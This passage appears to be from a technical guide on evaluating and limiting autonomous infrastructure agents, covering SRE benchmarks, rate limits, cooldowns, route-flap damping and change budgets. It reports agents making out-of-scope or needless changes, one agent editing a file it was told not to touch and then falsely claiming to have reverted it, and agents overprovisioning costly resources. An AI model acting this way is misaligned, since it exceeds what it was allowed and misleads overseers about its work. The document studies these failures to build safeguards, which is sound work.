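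The researchers compared ten methods on three applications, which had 11, 20 and 41 services. They ran the nine methods that use a language model with Kimi K2.5 and again with GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, Runbook, uses no AI. It looks up each alert in a fixed table and takes the listed action, such as a rollback when errors rise.

For each fault, a method earns a third of the credit for grouping the alerts correctly, a third for then identifying the cause, and a third for then repairing the fault. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and very little of it came from repairs. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active.

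The winner, Keep-agent, groups alerts with fixed rules and makes one call to a model for a diagnosis and a repair plan. RAG makes the same kind of call but lets the model group the alerts too. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools. OpsMem is a diagnosis method that the researchers connected to repair tools. ORBIT keeps a detailed record of open incidents. All results below except Runbook's are for Kimi K2.5.

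| Method | Score | Faults repaired | Changes executed in three runs | Changes outside the incident's scope | Harm to users (no action = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 41.3 | 1.7% | 69 | 1.4% | 92.1% |
| Runbook | 33.5 | 2.4% | 179 | 2.8% | 111.0% |
| ORBIT | 25.6 | 0% | 0 | None made | 92.8% |
| ReAct | 25.4 | 0.6% | 46 | 21.7% | 86.9% |
| RAG | 23.5 | 0% | 68 | 1.5% | 150.5% |
| OpsMem | 19.8 | 0% | 5 | 20.0% | 124.3% |

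Many of the changes fixed nothing. Keep-agent made 46% of its changes, and RAG 47%, to services with no live fault. ReAct chose faulty services more often but usually applied the wrong remedy, and 44 of its 46 changes were for faults that it never repaired.

ReAct's changes were also the most likely to fall outside the scope of the incident they were meant to fix, at 21.7% with Kimi K2.5 and 34.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Nearly all of its changes with Kimi K2.5 were to services that had a fault, so some of the out-of-scope changes must have been to faulty services that the agent linked to the wrong incident. An operator should record the incident an agent names as well as the service it changes, because a change made for the wrong reason may help only by accident.

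Most of the agents made few changes. ReAct made about one change for every four faults. As faults accumulated, it mainly wrote more reports, which rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per start. ORBIT made no changes and still scored slightly higher than ReAct. Low churn doesn't prove that an agent is competent, and a test that measured only churn would have ranked ORBIT first.

The harm figures, which give failed or slow requests as a percentage of those in the no-action run, are uncertain. ORBIT never acted either, so its figure should have been 100%, but it was 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. OpsMem's figure was 124.3% after only five changes. Either one of those changes did great damage or the measure varies a lot by chance. Tian and colleagues can't tell which, because they recorded only one no-action run for each release of the benchmark. RAG's 150.5% is a reason for concern, but it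 isn't a reliable estimate of the damage RAG caused.

Test results also depend on the choice of faults. When the researchers ran ReAct on one application with three random fault schedules, its score ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 and its share of out-of-scope changes from 13.6% to 59.3%. An operator who tested only the first schedule would have seen the best result on both measures.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

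A repair rate of 78.5% in SREGym seems hard to reconcile with one of at most 2.4% in SRE-Marathon. The choice of model explains little of the gap, because with the same model, Kimi K2.5, Stratus repaired about 40% of SREGym's failures while no agent in SRE-Marathon repaired more than 2.3%.

Time probably explains much more. In SREGym, average repair times ranged from about 6 to 22 minutes, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes. Faults in SRE-Marathon end after 4 to 12 minutes, so many of those repairs would have come too late there, even if the agent had no other faults to handle.

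Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct on shorter schedules in which every fault lasted until the end. It repaired 50% of faults when there were five and 18.3% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. With ten faults, the most common outcome was a change that didn't repair the fault. The short runs differed from the full ones in several other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of overlapping faults, but they do suggest that an agent can handle single incidents well and still fail when many faults overlap.

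Stronger models would probably do better than the two inexpensive ones Tian and colleagues chose, neither of which, they acknowledge, is the most capable available. In InfraBench, Claude Code's average score rose from 52.6% with Sonnet 4.6 to 89.2% with the newer Fable 5. That gain came on isolated tasks, typically with a 30-minute limit, so it may not carry over to a stream of overlapping faults. An operator should run the overlapping test with the model the agent will use.

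### Vague instructions

People also ask agents to do routine jobs, often without saying exactly what they mean. If a developer tells the lamp shop's agent to "remove the old checkout version" and there are two old versions, the agent can either ask which one to remove or guess.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents guess. They designed 69 routine jobs, such as restarting a test service or silencing a known alert, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The system and the correct action stayed the same, but the versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect an isolated system or a shared one. The agents worked without human approval, and software compared the system before and after each run to find changes that affected the wrong object or went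 further than necessary.

Of the runs in which the agents acted, they overstepped in one of these ways in 55.8% to 67.8%, depending on the agent and model. The share of all runs was lower, at 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often didn't act. The operator should report both figures, since an agent that rarely acts can overstep in a small share of all runs even if most of its actions are wrong.

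Agents made the most mistakes when the instruction was vague about the target. When it named the target precisely, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Vague wording about the action reduced the share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. The potential blast radius barely affected whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared system.

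Agents also exceeded their scope more often on the tasks closest to an infrastructure agent's work. They did so in 59.8% of runs that involved deployments and traffic, and in 77.2% of those that involved infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14% to 38% elsewhere. Many of these tasks use a shared mechanism, such as a routing file, where an edit meant for one service can affect others. The infrastructure figure comes from few tasks. The five combinations of agent and model mostly used small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best agents of late 2026 may have lower rates.

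How often an agent asks questions depends on both its model and the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in about 40% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, another coding agent. The operator should therefore test the complete agent rather than rely on results for its model. The test should also include some clear instructions, because otherwise an agent that asks about everything would get full marks.

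Agents also sometimes overstep clear instructions. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work. They rated 326 of these as high or critical severity. Over 65% happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration, tasks that change a system's state. Like the 70% figure for outages, this figure is a share of failures, not a risk per task. People are also more likely to report severe failures.

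The individual cases suggest also recording how accurately the agent reports its changes and how much its resources cost. In one case, a developer told an agent "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed to have reverted the change. The operator should compare the agent's account of its work with the change log. In another case, an agent set up an oversized database and duplicate services for a small development project, and the developer received a bill for $2,400 six months later. Al Hasan and Biswas put the reasonable cost at about $30. No service broke, so a test for outages alone would have missed the waste.

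### A pass criterion

An agent should pass only if it repairs faults, does so without many unnecessary changes, and leaves users better off than if it had done nothing. Three measures cover these requirements:

repair rate = faults the agent fixed that stayed fixed ÷ faults injected

excess changes per fault = (changes the agent made − changes in the smallest repairs of the faults it fixed) ÷ faults injected

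relative harm = failed or slow requests with the agent ÷ failed or slow requests with no action

For example, the lamp shop might require a repair rate of at least 70%, no more than one excess change per fault, and a relative harm below 100%. A shop with engineers on duty all night could set stricter limits than a shop where faults wait until morning.

Suppose the shop injects 40 faults and the agent fixes 30 of them, which would take at least 36 changes in total. If the agent makes 60 changes, its repair rate is 75% and it makes 0.6 excess changes per injected fault, so it passes on both measures. An agent that fixes the same 30 faults with 200 changes makes 4.1 excess changes per injected fault and fails.

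The agent should have to meet every limit separately, because an average could hide a bad result behind a good one. In SRE-Marathon, ORBIT made no excess changes but also no repairs. OpsMem with GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest relative harm, 77.4%, but it also repaired nothing. Every method would fail on its repair rate.

Measuring relative harm requires repeated runs, each paired with a no-action run on the same schedule of faults. In the no-action runs, each fault should last about as long as the shop's engineers usually take to fix it. Suppose relative harm averages 80% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After three pairs, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 114%, so the agent may still be making things worse. After ten pairs with the same average and spread, the limit is about 92%, so the agent passes.

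The operator should add two conditions from the other tests, that the agent makes no changes during the three days on a healthy system and that it never acts on the wrong target when an instruction is vague. A single violation should prompt an investigation even if the averages look good, because deleting the wrong database once could outweigh hundreds of good repairs.

Passing these tests justifies a cautious trial in production, not full autonomy. Zhao and colleagues point out that tests with injected faults can compare agents but don't establish how they behave when failures arise naturally. The operator could first let the agent read production data and propose changes that nobody executes, then compare its proposals with what the engineers did. The operator should also repeat the tests whenever the agent's model changes, because an upgrade that improves its repair rate could also increase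 the number of changes it makes.

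## Rate limits and cooldowns

An agent that passes its tests will still encounter situations in production that the tests didn't cover. A rate limit restricts how much damage the agent can do before somebody notices. It enforces a maximum number of changes per unit of time, with an allowance that refills as time passes. A cooldown is a minimum wait before the same thing may change again. Neither depends on anyone judging whether a change is sensible, so an agent can't get around them by persuading anyone, but they also block some changes that would have helped.

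### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket. The bucket starts with *B* tokens. Each change uses one, and the system refuses any change that arrives when the bucket is empty. New tokens arrive at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full again. In any period of length *t*, the number of changes that pass is therefore at most

*B* + *r* × *t*

The capacity *B* determines the largest burst, and the refill rate *r* determines the long-run pace.

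Suppose an agent with a bucket of 20 tokens that refills at 10 an hour repeats the clean-up mistake described earlier, in which an agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds. The first 20 deletions would take nine seconds at that speed. The bucket gains only a quarter of a token in 90 seconds, so the other 180 attempts would fail. An agent that kept retrying would need 18 hours to finish. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the real agent after a few tens of workloads.

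Twenty deletions can still do a lot of harm if they include training jobs with no saved progress. An agent that keeps retrying will also use each new token to delete another workload every six minutes, all night if nobody is watching. The operator should therefore treat repeated refusals as an alarm, pause the agent's session and call someone.

The right capacity depends on how easily people can reverse a change. A bucket of 20 may suit restarts, while database deletions might need a bucket of one. The refill rate does little to limit slow churn. With a bucket of 20 and a refill rate of 10 an hour, an agent can make 260 changes in its first day and more than 7,000 in a month, so an operator may also want a monthly limit. A token bucket also doesn't account for blast radius, since every change uses one token.

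A simpler limit allows a fixed number of changes in each clock hour, but it doesn't prevent bursts that span two hours. An agent with an allowance of 20 could make 20 changes at 1:59 and another 20 at 2:00, twice the burst that a token bucket of the same size would permit.

### What each limit should count

The system can keep a separate count for each agent, resource type, service or namespace. A namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes cluster that often belongs to one team.

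| Separate limit for each | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent stuck in a loop | Many agents acting at once |
| Resource type | A long run of, say, database deletions | Damage spread over several types |
| Namespace | Heavy damage to one team's work | Light damage to many teams' work |
| Service | Too many changes to checkout, whoever makes them | Damage spread over several services |

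Suppose a network fault sets off 15 alarms at the lamp shop, and a dispatcher starts an agent for each. If every agent has its own bucket of 20 tokens, they can make 300 changes to the checkout service at once and then another 150 an hour, without any agent exceeding its limit. The checkout service therefore needs its own bucket, which all the agents share. If that bucket holds 20 tokens, only 20 changes pass at first, however many agents are working.

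If the only bucket is shared, one busy agent can use up the tokens that the others need. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* similarly warns that when all agents share one pool of computing resources and one quota, a busy background agent can slow down the agents that serve users. The shop could combine per-agent and shared limits by giving each agent a bucket of 5 tokens and checkout a shared bucket of 20, and requiring a token from both for every change. Four runaway agents would then be needed to empty checkout's bucket.

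Per-agent rate limits require a trusted identity for each agent, because an agent that can rename itself can get a new allowance. They also require a single count shared by all copies of the proxy. If three copies count separately, a limit of 20 effectively becomes 60.

A rate limit can depend on where the caller is acting. Malhotra suggests letting a caller delete more workloads in its own namespace than it may modify in a shared one.

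### A cap on deletions with no bypass for agents

After the clean-up incident, a neighboring team built an admission webhook, a program that can refuse a write request before Kubernetes carries it out. According to Malhotra, the webhook caps deletions at a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource in each namespace. Routine clean-ups can proceed without approval, and because the allowance refills, an engineer who reaches the cap doesn't have to ask for permanently wider access.

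People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass does not work inside an agent session, so an agent can only ask a person to run the command. If agents could use the bypass, the cap would depend on the judgment it exists to limit, since an agent with a faulty selection might decide that its own clean-up was an exception. The webhook also only compares a count with a limit, regardless of the agent's reasons. This protects against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a log or web page redirect an agent.

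A per-namespace cap could still miss deletions spread across many namespaces. The clean-up incident affected about 20 engineers. If each had a separate namespace containing ten of the workloads, a cap of 20 deletions per namespace would have stopped none of the 200 deletions. A second cap on the agent's total across all namespaces would have stopped most of them.

A cap should also count the objects removed, because one request can remove many. Karpenter, for example, adds machines to a Kubernetes cluster and removes them. According to its *Disruption* documentation, deleting a NodePool (a group of machines with shared settings) causes Karpenter to shut down every machine in the group. A webhook that counted requests would record only one deletion.

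### Limits built into infrastructure

Some infrastructure software limits its own automation, and an operator should know which of those limits also apply to an agent.

After the October 2025 outage, AWS promised to add a "velocity control mechanism" to its load balancers to limit how much capacity they can remove. Lost capacity is a better guide to harm than the number of changes. The lamp shop could apply the same idea by forbidding its load balancer to remove more than one of the four checkout copies. If health checks then failed for three copies, the load balancer would remove one and keep using the other two. Shoppers would notice nothing if the checks were wrong, as they were at AWS. If the three copies really were failing, some shoppers would get errors, but sending all the traffic to the fourth copy might overload it and leave nobody able to pay.

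Kubernetes limits how fast it moves work off machines that have stopped responding. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, which covers version 1.36, the default is to wait five minutes and then empty at most one machine every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. When at least 55% of the machines in an availability zone are unhealthy, the rate falls to one every 100 seconds, or to zero if the cluster has 50 machines or fewer.

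Kubernetes moves work more slowly as failures multiply, because many simultaneous failures often have one cause, and moving work may not fix it. If every machine in one zone is unhealthy but other zones still work, Kubernetes returns to the normal rate, since the reason for having several zones is to be able to move work to a healthy one. If every machine in every zone appears unhealthy, Kubernetes treats this as a failure of its own connection to them and moves nothing.

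Karpenter uses disruption budgets, which limit how many machines it may take out of service at the same time. The default is 10% of each NodePool. For most purposes, the number it may still remove is

(total machines × 10%, rounded up) − machines being removed − machines not ready

In a group of ten machines with two not ready, this is below zero, so Karpenter won't replace a machine just to save money. Repairs follow a separate rule that leaves out the last term, because otherwise broken machines would block their own repair. Karpenter could therefore still repair one of the two. Automatic repair is an experimental option, and it stops if more than 20% of a group is unhealthy. The threshold is rounded up to a whole machine, so in a group of ten, repairs stop when three machines are unhealthy.

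A pod disruption budget protects a single service in a similar way. It limits how many of the service's copies, which Kubernetes calls pods, can be down at once. Software that respects the budget removes a pod by sending an eviction request, which Kubernetes rejects if too many pods are already down. But deleting a pod directly bypasses the budget, according to the Kubernetes documentation. An operator who relies on these budgets should therefore let the agent evict pods but not delete them.

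Karpenter's budgets have a similar gap. They restrict only Karpenter's own voluntary removals, so they won't stop an agent that deletes machines directly. The agent's deletions still count against the budgets, so Karpenter may postpone useful work while the agent keeps deleting. The budgets also don't stop Karpenter from removing machines that have reached their maximum age, which is 30 days by default.

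A disruption budget limits how much is out of service at once, so an agent can stay within it and still make many changes in a day. If only one copy of the checkout service may be down at a time and a replacement takes 30 seconds to start, the agent can evict 120 copies an hour. To limit churn, an operator also needs a token bucket.

### Cooldowns and separate thresholds

Flapping usually involves a few settings that change over and over, so a limit on the agent's total number of changes may not catch it. In the earlier example, a checkout copy that randomly failed 10% of its health checks caused about 22 changes an hour. The table compares two ways to reduce that number when health checks run every 30 seconds.

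| Rule | Changes an hour | Extra delay in removing a dead copy |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every check | 22 | None |
| Wait ten minutes after each change | At most 6 | Up to ten minutes |
| Remove a copy only after three failures in a row | 0.2 | One minute |

Three independent failures in a row have a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and this copy would fail three checks in a row about once every nine hours. Here the third rule is much better than a cooldown at both preventing churn and responding to a real failure. The calculation somewhat overstates the rule's advantage, because failed checks tend to cluster in practice. A copy that is slow for two minutes at a time would fail several checks in a row and still flap.

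A cooldown works whatever the cause of the repeated changes, so it is more useful when the cause is unknown. Its main danger is that it can prolong a mistake. If the agent sets the wrong memory limit at 2:00, a ten-minute cooldown prevents a correction until 2:10. The operator can let the agent undo its latest change at any time, as long as the undo starts a new cooldown. Otherwise, the agent could make and undo the same change indefinitely.

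An agent may respond to a blocked change by making a different one. If a cooldown prevents another restart of the checkout service, the agent might raise the memory limit or redirect traffic, because each of those actions has its own cooldown. A limit on repair attempts per incident would cover all three actions.

If an operator turns on repair by rebooting, Karpenter reboots a machine at most twice in 24 hours and replaces it if it needs repair again, because a fault that keeps returning after a reboot probably needs a different remedy. An agent that restarted a leaking checkout service every three hours would reach the same limit on its third attempt, and the operator could require it to hand the incident to a person. Karpenter keeps its count in memory, so the count resets when Karpenter restarts. An operator should store an agent's count somewhere that outlasts the session.

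Separate thresholds for acting and reversing also reduce flapping. The load balancer could remove a copy when its response time rises above 500 milliseconds and restore it only when it falls below 300. A copy that hovers between 450 and 550 milliseconds then causes one change. If the gap between the thresholds is too wide, though, a recovered copy may stay out of service for a long time.

Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes an autoscaler that prevents flapping with a stabilization window, a period of recent recommendations that it checks before acting. When reducing the number of copies, it uses the highest recommendation in the window. If traffic at the lamp shop leads to recommendations of six, four, five, six and four copies over a five-minute window, the service stays at six. It drops to four only after five minutes with no recommendation above four.

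The usual default stabilization windows, according to the training site KodeKloud, are zero seconds for adding copies and 300 seconds for removing them. The difference makes sense because running extra copies costs a little money, but having too few can lose sales. Five minutes doesn't suit every service. In *Set stabilizationWindowSeconds for HPA*, engineers at the software development platform GitLab considered a longer window after seeing server errors around rapid scaling events. By July 2022 they had adjusted the scale-down rules in production.

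The autoscaler can also limit how fast it adds or removes copies of a service. One example in *KEP-853*, the Kubernetes design document for these controls, allows at most one new copy every five minutes. Another disables scaling down, for cases where a separate process should decide when to remove copies. That setting could end a conflict in which an agent keeps raising the number of copies and the autoscaler keeps lowering it, but somebody must then make sure the agent removes the extra copies.

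### Route-flap damping

Internet engineers have used a more selective kind of cooldown since the 1990s, and they have measured its side effects. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. When a faulty link makes a route appear and disappear repeatedly, every router that receives the resulting updates has to process each one. In the 1990s, this could overload a router until it failed, and its failure caused more updates.

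In *BGP Route Flap Damping*, Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998) considered a fixed delay for every route. This needs no record of each route's history, but stopping flaps would take delays of tens of minutes to hours, which would also hold up routes that rarely change. They instead proposed a score for each route that rises each time the route disappears and decays while it is stable. When the score exceeds one threshold, the router stops using the route until the score falls below a second, lower threshold. Stable routes can therefore still change quickly.

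The original design counts withdrawals, but router makers convert them to points. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, list the defaults for Cisco's routers as 1,000 points for a withdrawal, suppression at 2,000, reuse at 750 and a half-life of 15 minutes. After *t* minutes without another flap, the score is

score after *t* minutes = starting score × 2^(−*t*/15)

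Three flaps in immediate succession give a score of 3,000. The route stays out of use until the score decays to 750, which takes two half-lives, or 30 minutes. The table shows the calculation for three flaps two minutes apart.

| Minute | Event | Score | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First flap | 1,000 | In use |
| 2 | Second flap | 912 + 1,000 = 1,912 | In use |
| 4 | Third flap | 1,743 + 1,000 = 2,743 | Suppressed |
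| 32 | Score falls to the reuse threshold | 750 | In use again |

An operator could keep the same kind of score for each setting an agent changes, but the half-life must suit the kind of churn. An agent that restarts checkout every three hours would never reach the threshold, because each restart's 1,000 points would decay to less than one before the next. With a half-life of 24 hours, the third restart would raise the score to about 2,760 and block a fourth. Villamizar and colleagues suggest using two sets of values, one with fast decay and a low threshold for severe flapping, and one with slow decay and a higher threshold for milder, prolonged flapping.

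The operator also has to decide which state to keep while a setting is blocked. Villamizar and colleagues recommend delaying the use of an unstable route but not its removal, and suppressing the route more readily when another exists. The lamp shop could keep one flapping checkout copy out of service while the other three work. If all four were flapping, the same rule would take them all out of service, and customers couldn't check out.

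Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) found in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* that damping could suppress a route for up to an hour after it disappeared just once and came back. When a route disappears, the routers that used it try other paths before treating the destination as unreachable. Each attempt produces an update, and routers farther away count those updates as further flaps. In one example with five fully connected routers, a single withdrawal caused a neighboring router to receive three announcements of new paths and one withdrawal, which raised the route's score to almost 2,500 under Cisco's defaults. When the original route returned, the neighbor did not use it for at least 15 minutes.

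In simulations, Pei, Massey and Zhang also found that damping works as intended only when a route keeps flapping. After a small number of flaps, damping makes the network slower to settle.

A limit on an agent's changes could fail in the same way. If the agent makes one repair to the checkout service and control loops respond by replacing 30 copies of it, a score that counts all 31 changes would block the next repair. The score should count only the agent's own change. Mao and colleagues tested a related remedy that ignores a series of changes in the same direction. Routers typically produce such a series while searching for a path after a failure. The remedy removed the unwanted suppression in every network layout they studied. An operator could similarly ignore the steps of a planned rollout from 10% to 100% of users and count only reversals.

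Many network operators turned damping off after the 2002 findings. Pelsser and colleagues later recommended a suppression threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators, based on one week of measurements at a router in 2010.

| Suppression threshold | Blocks of addresses suppressed | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

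Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 lost more than half of the reduction in churn, but it avoided suppressing 90% of the affected blocks, many of which had caused little churn. The higher threshold still helped because 3% of the blocks caused 36% of the updates. RIPE, a forum for network operators, published almost the same reductions, with somewhat larger shares of blocks suppressed. An operator who chose a threshold only by how much churn it prevented would choose 2,000, which also suppresses the most blocks that cause little churn.

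Pelsser and colleagues asked manufacturers to leave their defaults unchanged so that existing networks would keep working. Operators therefore had to raise the threshold themselves. *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (Gray, Mosig and colleagues, 2020) estimated that at least 9% of the networks measured still used damping, most of them with the old defaults. An agent's limits could also go out of date unnoticed, so an operator should review them whenever the agent or its work changes.

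Pelsser and colleagues also suggested a test mode in which a router calculates which routes it would suppress but keeps using them all. The lamp shop could test a token bucket in the same way by logging, for a few weeks, the changes the bucket would have refused while still allowing them. If most of those changes were useful, the bucket is too small or refills too slowly.

### Allowances for emergencies

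Suppose the lamp shop's main data center fails, and moving the service to another one takes 60 changes. With a bucket of 20 tokens that refills at 10 an hour, the first 20 changes pass immediately and the other 40 take four hours, so the limit would prolong the outage.

Raising the ordinary limit to 60 would solve this problem but also triple the damage from a runaway loop on any other day. It would be safer to let the engineer on call open a separate emergency bucket of 60 tokens that works only for the steps of the tested failover procedure and expires after an hour. If the engineer takes ten minutes to respond, the failover starts ten minutes late, which is far better than finishing four hours late. As with the webhook's bypass, the agent should be able to request the bucket but not open it.

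A team with nobody on duty at night might let an independent alarm open the emergency bucket, though this is riskier than having a person open it. During AWS's outage, automatic failovers removed healthy capacity until engineers disabled automatic failover, so even an emergency allowance needs a ceiling. It should also be limited to specific actions. Karpenter and Kubernetes restrict repairs when many machines fail together because more repairs of the same kind may not help. Moving traffic away from a failed data center may still help, so the emergency bucket could permit only that.

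Attackers could also try to use up an agent's tokens. Pelsser and colleagues note that an attacker can create false flaps to make routers suppress a victim's route. Anyone who can trigger the lamp shop's alarms might likewise get the agent to use up its tokens on harmless incidents before a real attack. A separate emergency bucket would limit the effect, as long as the same false alarms couldn't open it.

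A limit can also stop an agent partway through a job. If a repair needs 30 changes and the bucket has 20 tokens, the system may end up in a state that nobody has tested. Something similar happened during the AWS outage, though the cause was a shortage of new servers rather than a limit on changes. Automation had started to replace the machines behind some clusters of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, but couldn't launch the new ones. The clusters were stuck in a "modifying" state and couldn't answer queries. AWS didn't finish restoring them until early the next morning.

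Before making the first change, the agent should reserve enough rate-limit tokens to complete the whole job and to undo it. A job with 12 changes and 12 steps to undo them needs 24 tokens, so the rate limiter should reject it at the start if the bucket holds only 20. The order of the changes also matters. Karpenter normally waits until a replacement machine is ready before removing the old one, so the old one is still running if the replacement fails.

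A limit that helps a system recover can also block customers' requests after the recovery. AWS's overloaded system recovered after engineers restricted incoming work, but many customers still received "request limit exceeded" errors when they tried to launch servers. Engineers began relaxing the limits at 11:23 a.m. and finished by 1:50 p.m., more than nine hours after they first restricted the work. Lifting the limits sooner might have overloaded the system again, and AWS's account doesn't show how much sooner would have been safe.

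### Changes that wait in a queue

When an agent reaches its limit, the system can refuse the next change or queue it. Queuing preserves the agent's pending changes, but it can be dangerous. If the system in the clean-up example queued the 180 remaining deletions, it would carry them out one by one over the next 18 hours. Ending the agent's session might not empty the queue, so the deletions could continue long after the engineers thought they had stopped the problem.

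A sensible change may be wrong by the time it runs. If a developer releases a fix while a rollback is queued, the rollback will remove the fix. This is the same kind of error as the stale plan in the AWS outage, except that here the safeguard causes the delay.

Refusing the change is usually safer. The refusal should include the reason and when a token will be available, and the agent should inspect the system again before it retries. Otherwise it may repeat the old request until it succeeds. With a refill rate of 10 tokens an hour, a token arrives within six minutes, so a change that is still needed won't wait long unless other agents take the tokens first.

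Some changes have to wait, such as those that need a quiet period. As described earlier, each write must succeed only if the settings haven't changed since the agent read them. The operator can also give each queued change an expiry time and limit the length of the queue. As a related safeguard, AWS promised that the system that sends network settings to new servers would accept less incoming work as its queue grew.

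## Change budgets, freezes and approvals

A rate limit controls how fast an agent makes changes, but an operator must also decide how many changes a service can tolerate each month. A change budget sets that total, usually counting riskier changes more heavily. The operator can derive the budget from how much failure the service is allowed.

### From an error budget to a change budget

An error budget is the amount of failure a service's reliability target allows in a given period, calculated as one minus the target. In *Tenets of SRE*, Treynor Sloss (2017) explains that Google uses error budgets because almost no service needs to work 100% of the time. Users can't tell 100% from 99.999% when their own laptops, Wi-Fi and electricity fail far more often. Once a business has chosen a target below 100%, developers may use the error budget for anything, including risky launches, as long as they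 don't exceed it.

If the lamp shop sets a target of 99.9% for checkout, the service may fail for 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days, or 43.2 minutes. Suppose the shop allots half of this, 21.6 minutes, to its agent and keeps the rest for hardware faults and its engineers' own changes. The agent's budget is then

change budget = minutes allotted ÷ (chance of failure per change × average minutes per failure)

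If 2% of the agent's changes fail and a failure causes 6 minutes of downtime on average, the agent may make 21.6 ÷ (0.02 × 6), or 180 changes in 30 days. At a failure rate of 5%, it may make only 72.

The formula assumes that the organization knows the failure rate and the average impact of a failure, and that neither rises as the agent makes more changes. It also assumes that failures don't overlap and that every minute of failure is equally harmful.

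### Testing the assumptions

The failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analyzed over a million changes to financial firms' production systems in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of changes caused an incident, rising to 3.8% for major changes, but only 14% of the incidents affected customers. At 1.6%, the lamp shop's formula gives a budget of 225 changes. If the shop counts only failures that customers notice, the rate falls to about 0.2% and the budget rises to about 1,600. An error budget normally covers only failures that affect users, so the second rate is the right one, provided the average cost is also calculated from those failures.

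Other companies' rates are a poor substitute for the shop's own. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) found in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* that about 5% of code changes at Amazon's streaming service led to an incident serious enough for a formal review. The difference between this figure and the FCA's could come from the systems, the changes or the definitions.

Even if the shop's estimates are exactly right, 180 changes is a generous budget. That many changes would cause an average of 3.6 failures a month, and four would use 24 minutes, which is more than the agent's share. If failures are independent and each uses exactly 6 minutes, the agent has a 49% chance of exceeding its share in any month it uses its whole change budget. To reduce that chance to 10%, the shop would have to cut the budget to about 87 changes.

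Rare, severe failures are a bigger problem. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many other companies' websites, had two large outages in late 2025. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"*, the first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November, and the second affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes on 5 December. Each followed a configuration change that reached the whole network almost at once. One change involved a data file for bot-detection software, and the other a control flag. Cloudflare traced both outages to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid.

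A failure as long as the November outage would use up three months of the lamp shop's error budget, or six months of its agent's share. The amount used also depends on how the operator counts downtime. Averaged over all applications, the December outage comes to 7 minutes (28% of 25 minutes), close to the shop's assumed average, but the affected customers lost the full 25 minutes.

An average of 6 minutes could hide a failure of this size. Suppose 99 failures in 100 last 4.75 minutes and the other lasts 130. The average is 6 minutes, but an operator with 50 past failures has a 61% chance of never having seen a long one. That operator would then calculate a budget of 227 changes instead of 180. Counting more carefully wouldn't solve the problem, because the first change of the month could cause the long outage.

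The FCA's data also suggest that failed changes tend to cause more severe incidents than other failures do. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that changes caused 7.4% of customer-facing incidents in 2019 but 24% of the incidents that firms rated highly severe.

Some minutes of failure do more harm than others. Customers of Slack, the workplace messaging service, said interruptions became more disruptive after about ten minutes, and that they would treat anything shorter as a "blip". One hour-long failure may therefore do more harm than ten six-minute failures, although both use the same amount of an error budget.

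A change budget is useful for limiting the total harm from many small risks. For a change that could use up the whole error budget in one failure, the operator should instead limit how far the damage can spread or require a second person's approval.

### Weighting changes by risk

A budget of 180 changes treats restarting one copy of checkout and rewriting the routing rule for the whole shop as equal. Risk weights correct this by charging more for changes with a higher expected cost. The cost of a failure depends on how many users it reaches, how long it takes someone to notice it, and how long it takes to reverse:

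expected cost of a change = chance of failure × share of users affected × (minutes to notice + minutes to undo)

The shop can give a weight of 1 to a change with the expected loss used earlier, 0.12 minutes, and weight other changes in proportion. The agent then has a budget of 180 points. The figures below are invented, and the last row assumes that the shop treats a wrong price as a failure.

| Change | Chance of failure | Shoppers affected | Minutes to notice | Minutes to undo | Weight |
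|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of four checkout copies | 2% | 25% | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Roll back the checkout release | 2% | 100% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Edit the routing rule | 5% | 100% | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Change how long the catalogue stores old prices | 2% | 20% | 115 | 5 | 4 |

The agent could use its points for 720 restarts or 45 changes to the price setting. The price setting has the highest weight even though it affects the fewest shoppers, because a wrong price triggers no alarm and nobody notices for almost two hours.

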